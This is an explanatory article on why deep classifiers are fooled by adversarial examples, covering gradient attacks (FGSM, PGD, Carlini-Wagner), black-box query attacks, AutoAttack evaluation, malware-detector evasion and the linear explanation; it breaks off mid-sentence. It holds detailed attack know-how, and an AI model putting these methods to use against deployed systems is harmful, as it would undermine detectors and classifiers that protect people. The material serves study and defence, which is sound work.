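# Why deep learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples: input dimension, opacity and attack transfer

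## What is an adversarial example, and why is deep learning singled out?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The most familiar examples are photographs. An image classifier labels the original correctly but gets the altered copy wrong, even though a person comparing the two sees little or no difference. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one of their demonstrations, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every photograph in a varied set an ostrich after barely visible changes.

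Most research since then concerns deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. The steps use adjustable numbers called parameters. Networks often have millions of parameters, and the largest networks have many billions. Training sets these numbers from labelled examples.

### A classifier as a function

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes such as cat and truck, are 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet collection commonly use images of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. With each number scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image is a point in a space with one dimension per number. This input space contains every possible image of that size, and nearly all of them look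 like static.

A classifier is a function that takes such a point, scores each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The points it classifies as "cat" make up the decision region for cat. Every point gets an answer, so the ten regions fill the whole space, including the points that look like static. The decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and the two highest scores are equal. An adversarial example is close to a correctly classified picture but on the wrong side of a boundary.

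Finding that step requires the loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an input. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change, and it points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them in the opposite direction to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this gradient has 3,072 slopes, which show how to nudge each colour value to make the network more wrong.

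### What the attacker may do

To make "slightly" precise, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and count only changes whose size stays within it. They usually measure size with either the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10 the standard ℓ∞ budget, which the public leaderboard RobustBench also uses, is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move all 3,072 values in an image up or down by at most 8 steps each, about 3% of the range. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over all of them. Figures for the two norms are not interchangeable, because a change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the same images.

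An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong answer, say "truck" for a picture of a cat. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters but can still query the model and observe its answers, or train a separate model, called the surrogate, build the attack on that, and try the result on the victim model. If the attack works on the victim, it has transferred. Black-box attackers still know something about the system, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field. Someone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, already knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data were pictures of animals.

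### Three definitions of the error

It is less obvious than it looks what should count as a wrong answer on an altered picture. Write x for the original, x′ for the altered version, f for the classifier and c for the true label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three conditions:

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The classifier's answer is different from its answer on the original.
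- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered picture as it now is.
- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original.

The prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions are the same if the classifier was right about the original input. The corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are the same if the alteration doesn't change the true class. All three coincide when both assumptions hold, and Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that both nearly hold when the classifier is accurate and the allowed alteration is small.

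A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples in the error-region sense, because it is never wrong. It can still have them in the other two senses if the allowed perturbation is large enough to turn a real horse into a real deer. Mathematical proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable therefore depend on which definition they use.

The exceptions also occur in practice. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled a very robust network at the 8/255 budget. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. Benchmarks follow the corrupted-instance definition: they keep the original label and count the network's answer as wrong when it differs from that label. By that estimate, a classifier that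 labelled pictures exactly as people do would score around 90%.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups found the effect independently while looking for different things. Biggio, Corona and colleagues worked in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), they studied detectors that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless by counting keywords. Keywords are easy to add to a file but hard to remove, so they only added keywords, using the gradient of the detector's score to choose additions that would lower it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, which sums weighted keyword counts. The same method made a classifier misclassify a handwritten 3 as a 7.

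Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because their score was almost flat away from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave no useful direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the attack began to work on the networks too. The earlier failure was therefore poor evidence that the networks were robust, and researchers have had to relearn several times that a failed attack doesn't show a model is robust.

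Security researchers were surprised that nonlinear models were vulnerable too. Attacks on linear spam filters went back to 2004, as Biggio and Roli recount, but many people thought nonlinear classifiers were safer. In another 2013 study, only 0.025% of the malicious files got past a nonlinear detector. The researchers credited the detector's complicated internal transformation, but they had used an attack suited to linear models.

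Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, not to study attacks. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the label the network gave it. According to Biggio and Roli, the researchers expected to see substantial changes to the background or to the structure of the object. The changes they found were nearly invisible.

This was puzzling because the networks generalised well to photographs they had never seen, and researchers assumed they would also correctly classify slightly altered versions of photographs they had classified correctly. Tests with random noise seem to support this assumption. On handwritten digits, tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made one small network misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused the same network no errors. Accuracy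 was still 51% with noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the errors lie in small "pockets" of input space that random sampling rarely hits, although their search found one close to every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on entirely different examples, so the pockets could not be accidents of a single training run.

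### Robust accuracy and how little of it there is

Szegedy and colleagues asked how small a change can be and still cause an error. Modern benchmarks instead set a maximum size for the change and measure robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. Nobody can check every permitted change, so in practice researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the measured figure is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it.

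In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to keep the bound tight by running every model against AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and by welcoming stronger attacks from outside. They exclude models with random internal steps and models whose input gradients are generally zero, because these features often hamper the attack without removing the errors. Even so, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first in the table, but a stronger attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

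Nearly every leading entry relies on adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked versions of its own training pictures. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training solves a nested problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label of x, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner part finds the worst permitted change to each picture for the current network, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to do well on the changed pictures. Because of the inner search, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

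These are four entries from the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, with 300 million synthetic images (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

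The first row shows the original phenomenon. The network classifies about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but none of them under attack. The last row is the best official result, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that model as number one in June 2026. The model loses 20 points of accuracy to an attack that most people would not notice. The best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. Bunzel also found that adversarially trained models at this budget are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

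A higher figure, 76.63%, followed in September, when Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) published *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They used a network built from coupled oscillators, without adversarial training. The network starts from a random internal state, which makes it ineligible for the leaderboard, and they tested it with a version of AutoAttack meant for randomised models. They warn against comparing the results directly. If the result survives attacks designed specifically against this network, it will be important, because the established approach seems close to its limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and estimated that reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

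### The claim under examination

Attempts to explain why deep networks are so easily fooled tend to combine three observations: their inputs have very many dimensions, nobody can read the function they have learned as they could a short list of rules, and attacks transfer from one model to another. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues already describes all three, in its discussion of high-dimensional pockets of error, "uninterpretable solutions", and altered images that fool networks trained on other data.

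Each observation could be true without explaining the errors. The property it describes might cause them, make them harder to fix, or only help attackers exploit them, and evidence for one of these roles is not evidence for another.

High input dimension is the most natural candidate cause. Changing each coordinate by up to 8/255 allows a much longer step in 150,528 dimensions than in 3,072. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial examples get easier to make as image resolution rises, though they leave open whether geometry or network design is responsible. The number of parameters is a separate matter, though it is often confused with input dimension. The CIFAR-10 networks that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their curves range from 6 million to 316 million parameters, but all take 3,072 numbers as input.

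The case that opacity causes the vulnerability is weaker. A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient mechanically without understanding the network, and the linear detector that Biggio and colleagues defeated was about as readable as a classifier can be. But opacity could easily make the vulnerability harder to repair. An engineer who cannot tell which computation produced an error has little choice but to retrain the whole model and test it again.

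Transfer helps attackers, who can work on a surrogate model when the target's parameters are secret. It doesn't cause any single model's mistakes, which exist whether or not other models share them, but it is evidence about what does. When networks trained on separate sets of pictures fail on the same altered image, bad luck in one training run is an unlikely explanation. The cause is more likely to be something the networks have in common, such as the kind of data they learned from or the way they were built.

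## How is an adversarial example made?

A white-box attacker computes the input gradient with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients when training a network. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers, and it can continue past the first layer to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for every colour value.

The attacker's task is the inner half of adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out:

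maximise over δ: L(θ; x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and minimises the loss instead. Both kinds of attack use the loss as a proxy for the real goal, changing the highest-scoring class, because that class changes abruptly at the decision boundary and provides no gradient to follow towards it.

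### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a deep network no formula gives the maximum, so attackers have to search for it. The cheapest search takes a single step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; x, y))

Here ∇ₓ L is the input gradient, and the sign function replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Every colour value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The steepness of a slope doesn't affect how far its value moves, because the ℓ∞ limit lets each value change by up to ε regardless of the others, and the attacker gains nothing by changing one by less.

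The method was crude but effective. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 per pixel raised a simple one-layer classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the paper's best-known illustration, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

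For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the budget can do better than the one this method finds, because the slopes are the same everywhere. Suppose, for example, that a classifier takes five inputs, multiplies them by the weights 2, −1, 3, −2 and 1, adds up the results and subtracts 0.8. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". The attacker has a picture of a cat and a budget of 0.05.

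| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | |
| Original value | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Weight × original | 1.20 | −0.40 | 1.50 | −1.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Change | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | |
| Altered value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| Weight × altered | 1.10 | −0.45 | 1.35 | −1.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The original score is 1.20 − 0.80 = 0.40, so the answer is "cat". The loss for a cat rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by ε and raises each input that has a negative weight by ε. This reduces the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The new score is 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, so the answer is "dog". With thousands of inputs, the sum has thousands of terms, so a very small change to each input can be enough to change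 the answer.

Moving each of the five inputs up or down by 0.05 gives 32 possible combinations. Only the one in the table crosses the boundary, so choosing each direction at random would fail 31 times out of 32 on average. The next best combination still leaves a score of 0.05.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

In a deep network the slopes change as the picture changes, so the signs at the starting point may be wrong halfway through a long step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

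x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

The number α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the permitted region if the step has taken it outside. (The attack climbs the loss. "Descent" comes from writing the same search as minimising the negative loss.) One run goes as follows:

1. Start at the original picture or at a random point within the budget around it.
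2. Compute the input gradient there and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from its original.
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 1, so that the result is still a picture.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

The attacker then restarts from other random points and keeps the picture with the highest loss, or stops as soon as the model makes an error. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses typical settings of 50 steps of size ε/4, with five restarts. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 8 colour levels, each step is 2 levels. In a run that starts from the original picture, the budget would let a pixel value of 250 on the 0 to 255 scale rise to 258, but the third upward step would take it to 256, so clipping holds it at 255.

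Under an ℓ2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of the signs of its entries. If the Euclidean length of the total change exceeds ε, projection scales the change down to length ε.

A search that only ever increases the loss can get stuck at a local maximum well below the highest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the changes that led to them were nearly at right angles to one another, yet their losses were almost the same. An ordinary network therefore has many unrelated adversarial versions of a single picture, and they are easy to find. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than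 PGD. The conjecture held up fairly well for networks like theirs, but PGD failed badly against some later defences that other attacks defeated.

### The smallest change that works

PGD looks for the change that gives the highest loss within a fixed size limit, called the budget. A minimum-distortion attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Researchers can use the resulting distances, one for each picture, to calculate the robust accuracy at every budget at once.

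For the five-input classifier, the shortest change in Euclidean length that reaches the boundary is perpendicular to it and alters each input in proportion to its weight. Its length is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or 0.40/√19, which is about 0.092. The fast gradient sign change above had a length of 0.112. A deep network has curved boundaries and no such formula. The DeepFool attack treats the network as linear around the current picture, steps towards the nearest boundary of that approximation and repeats until the label changes.

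Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built a slower and stronger search. Asking an optimiser for the smallest δ that gives the network's answer the value t doesn't work well, because the condition is all or nothing. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The values Zᵢ are the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With κ set to 0, the penalty f is the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target class's logit, and it falls to zero once the two are equal. After that, the attack only has to reduce the size of the change. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ.

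The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the search stays at the original picture, and if it is too large, the search finds the easiest error regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Clipping pixel values can leave an optimiser stuck in a flat region, so they instead wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over v.

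Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties. The best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, the cross-entropy loss that most earlier attackers had used. Cross-entropy, the negative log-probability used in training, is almost flat around a confidently classified picture and then steepens rapidly, so no single value of c suits the whole search.

Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. The defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image. It had hidden the gradients useful to an attacker without correcting the network's errors, a failure known as gradient masking.

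### Attacking without the parameters

Someone who can only submit pictures and read the answers cannot run backpropagation. They can attack a surrogate and hope the result transfers, or they can measure the slopes of the victim model directly. To measure one slope, the attacker raises a single colour value by a tiny amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

slope for input i ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

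Here eᵢ stands for a change to input i alone. The estimate takes two queries per input, so the number of queries grows in direct proportion to the input dimension. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated this number for Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299×299-pixel pictures. Each picture has 268,203 numbers, so a full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients. They made the attack practical by updating a few coordinates at a time and starting with the most important ones.

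It is cheaper to change all the inputs at once in random directions. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew n random vectors uⱼ, queried the network on both sides of the picture along each, and averaged the vectors in proportion to their effect on the target's probability P:

estimated gradient = (1 / 2nσ) · Σⱼ [ P(x + σuⱼ) − P(x − σuⱼ) ] · uⱼ

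The small number σ sets how far each probe goes. They used the estimate in PGD to run targeted attacks on the same network, Inception-v3, changing each colour value by at most 0.05.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2,700,000 |

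The first attack typically took about a fiftieth of the queries that the coordinate method would need for one full gradient. An attacker with less information must start from a picture of the target class and move it towards the original while keeping the target as the top label. When the service returns only labels, the attacker makes many copies of the picture with random noise added and uses the share that keep the target label as a substitute score. One commercial service at the time charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack with full probabilities would cost around $22, and the label-only attack about $6,500.

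High input dimension makes adversarial examples slower for this attacker to find, whatever its effect on how many exist. *AutoZOOM* (2018) cites a convergence rate of √(d/T) for descent with estimated gradients, where d is the number of dimensions and T the number of iterations. To keep that rate constant, T must grow in proportion to d, so a standard ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers would need 49 times as many iterations as a CIFAR-10 picture.

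The penalty is smaller in practice because attackers don't need an accurate gradient. *Prior Convictions* (2018) reports an experiment in which a random 20% of a step's coordinates had the true gradient's sign and the rest had random signs. That single step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) therefore estimates only the signs. AutoZOOM searches a space with fewer dimensions and expands the result to the full input size.

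Some attacks don't use gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of the picture, keeps the change if it helps the attack, and then tries another square. On ImageNet, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier method. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, noticed that untargeted random searches waste queries drifting between wrong classes. Committing early to the leading wrong class raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points and cut the average number of iterations by up to 43% on a standard ImageNet network. It did not help attacks that estimated gradients.

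An attacker with unlimited queries would learn the classifier's function completely, so *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats black-box and white-box attacks as two ends of one scale. It also proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to match a white-box attack. The bound depends on how varied the classifier's possible decision boundaries are. Keeping the parameters secret therefore increases the number of queries an attacker needs, by an amount that depends heavily on what else the service reveals.

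### From a list of numbers to a real object

The methods described so far produce a list of numbers. Turning that list into something a real system will accept can be trivial or very hard, depending on the kind of input.

Even with digital images, which are the easy case, the attacker has to round the result, because the search treats colour values as continuous but an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding rarely spoils an attack that changes each pixel by 10%. Carlini and Wagner's changes were so small that rounding could undo them, so they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the attack worked again. On Inception-v3, they could sometimes cause an error by changing only the last binary digit of each colour value, the smallest change an image file can store.

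A printed object has to fool a camera under changing light and from different angles, and the printer may not reproduce every colour (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Vulnerabilities*). To handle this, attackers usually simulate many views and follow the average gradient across them. The resulting change must work for all the views together, so it generally has to be larger than one made for a single file.

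An attacker cannot change text by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. Moving that vector along the gradient usually produces a vector that matches no token. The attacker can still use the gradient to judge which words matter most, but must then replace them with real words or misspellings that keep the meaning intact.

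Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) put these cases into one framework in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, documents or sound recordings, and the feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier works on. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into its list x = φ(z). For software, this mapping typically runs only one way, because many programs share the same list, some lists match no program, and there is no gradient from the list back to the code.

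An attack in problem space must therefore find a sequence of real edits, T, and Pierazzi and colleagues set out four things to specify about them: which edits are available, what the object must still do afterwards, whether it would look genuine to a person, and whether it would survive routine processing such as compression or the removal of unused code. Meeting these demands usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to touch. If δ* is the ideal change to the list, the edited object gives

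φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

where η collects the side effects. Adding one function call to a program, for example, may require importing other code, and that code has features of its own. The side effects follow no gradient and can help or hurt the attack.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a successful change in feature space is necessary but not sufficient for a problem-space attack. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can turn every permitted change to the feature vector into a valid edit of the object. Digital images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently, so research on images can treat the vector and the object as the same thing. Files and physical objects often don't meet it, so a proof that every input has a misclassified vector nearby would not show whether anyone could build the corresponding object.

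The gap is no guarantee of safety, though. The group tested a well-known Android malware detector, a linear classifier that checks for the presence of features such as permissions and web addresses, on about 170,000 apps. With full knowledge of the detector, they copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for the new code never to run, so that the malware behaved as before. Every app they modified successfully got past the detector, typically after a few minutes' work. (They left out apps on which their code-analysis tool crashed.)

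Researchers repeated the test on a hardened detector that spread its weights more evenly to force attackers to change more features. The attack changed more features but still succeeded every time, and the finished apps looked much like those made for the original detector. Because one transplanted piece of code can alter many features at once, counting altered features had overstated the hardened detector's robustness. A norm is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort when the attacker edits pixels one by one, but it may be a poor measure elsewhere.

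### AutoAttack, and what a failed attack proves

Mądry and colleagues popularised reporting accuracy under a PGD attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that this accuracy depends heavily on the attack's settings. Researchers who proposed a defence usually chose those settings themselves, and a badly chosen step size or too few restarts made the defence look better.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss appears if all of a network's logits are multiplied by 1,000. The network's answers stay the same, but the probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. One published CIFAR-10 model had nearly this problem without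 any rescaling. It classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly and 79.67% under an improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a wider set of attacks.

Their replacement for the loss divides one difference between logits by another:

DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Their improved search, Auto-PGD, also adjusts its step size automatically. It begins with steps of 2ε, checks progress at intervals, and halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

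AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted version of a new loss, a minimum-distortion attack called FAB, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. A picture counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it. The variety matters because different defences defeat different attacks. One model, whose designers had reported 31.4% accuracy under attack, kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against the version with the new loss.

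Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks, with the same settings, on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The figure was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the one exception, the original paper's figure was 0.03 points lower than theirs, but it came from a search with 180 restarts that used far more computation.

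AutoAttack became the standard because of this record and because it needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives the usual reasons for choosing it: fixed settings, automatic checks on whether the search has converged, and a diverse set of attacks. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack.

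Even a good attack can fail because of how it is implemented in software. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attack implementations on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best results of all of them combined. Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The differences came from details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Someone using the second library could have mistaken a fragile model for a robust one.

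Anyone can check that an altered picture fools the model, which proves that the model is vulnerable on the original picture, but a failed search does not prove that no such alteration exists. At a budget of 8 colour levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 settings. That makes roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures, and an attack tests only a few thousand of them. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

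A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change to a picture can alter the label. Such proofs are much harder to obtain, and in 2020 the networks that allowed them performed well below adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. The proofs work better on handwritten digits. Croce and Hein compared the two bounds for one digit classifier trained to allow such proofs, at a budget of 0.3. The designers' own attack had left an accuracy of 96.38%, AutoAttack lowered it to 93.96%, and the proof guaranteed at least 93.32%.

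## Why do many small input changes add up?

A shift of 8 colour levels barely changes a pixel, and a single pixel usually has little influence on a network's answer. According to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an attacker can still change the answer because the network adds up thousands of these small influences, and the attacker can choose the shifts so that their effects all go in the same direction.

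### The linear argument

In the five-input example, the fast gradient sign method moved the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a linear classifier with n inputs, whose weights have an average absolute value of m, that shift is

ε · Σ |wᵢ| = εmn

Each input contributes only about εm, but the n contributions don't cancel, so their total can grow with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

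Random noise of the same strength does far less. If each input moves up or down by ε at random, about half the contributions raise the score and the rest lower it. They mostly cancel, and what remains typically has a size of about

ε · √(Σ wᵢ²) ≈ εm√n

If the weights are of similar size, the attacker's change is about √n times as effective as random noise of the same strength, where n is the number of input values. That factor is 28 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a standard ImageNet image. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that tailored changes fooled a network every time, while random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors in the same network.

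Training with random noise is a poor defence for the same reason. In the 2014 paper, a network trained on digits with random changes of ±0.25 per pixel still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained normally. Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%, at least against the one-step attack used in training.

### How linear is a deep network?

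Deep networks are built from nearly linear parts, though the networks as a whole are not linear. Most networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides input space into a huge number of regions and computes a linear function within each. Designers prefer nearly linear parts because they make training easier, but the 2014 paper argues that this near-linearity also makes networks easy to attack.

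The main evidence for the linear explanation in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that the fast gradient sign method, which is exact only for linear models, works so well on deep ones. Besides fooling digit classifiers, one step of the method made a CIFAR-10 network misclassify 87.15% of pictures, with changes of about a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. The paper also reports how a network's ten logits changed as a picture of a 4 was moved steadily further along the attack direction. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur only in small pockets, at least along the direction an attacker would choose.

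*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly by computing which linear regions lie between a picture and its attacked copy. The two were in different regions, and the network was significantly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

The extra bending along attack directions rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which the picture and its altered copy share one linear region. But the contributions can still add up if the slopes change only slightly at each border, because the gradient may point mostly the same way across many regions. The linear sum should therefore be treated as an approximation.

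Small input changes do not have to add up this way in a deep network. A network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any reasonable function, including one that stays constant around every training picture and still gives different classes different answers. A linear classifier cannot do that, and ordinary training does not require a deep network to do it.

### Does the target move too?

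The attack succeeds only if the change in the score, εmn, is large enough to move it past the decision boundary. Dube (2018), in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, objects that the linear argument treats the distance to that boundary as fixed. Adding inputs lengthens both the image and weight vectors, so the original score grows too, and a small ε may never be enough to move it across the boundary.

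Dube also claims that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples at all. The proof relies on there being points arbitrarily far from the boundary, for any number of inputs. That is true in unlimited space, but pictures have values between 0 and 1, and a model's vulnerability depends on how far those pictures lie from the boundary. The 2014 paper had already tested a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25, a visible change that left the digits readable.

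The objection is still useful because it shows that the shift has to be compared with the original score. Suppose a classifier separates bright pictures from dark ones by averaging the pixel values. Each weight is 1/n, so εmn = ε, and extra dimensions don't help the attacker, who can move the average by at most ε whether the picture has a thousand pixels or a million.

How much the attacker gains therefore depends on how fast the weights shrink as inputs are added. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the 2014 argument had overlooked this shrinkage. Before training, engineers normally give a neuron with n inputs random weights of size about 1/√n. Much larger weights would make the signal grow from layer to layer, and much smaller ones would make it fade away. With weights of that size,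 the attacker's shift becomes

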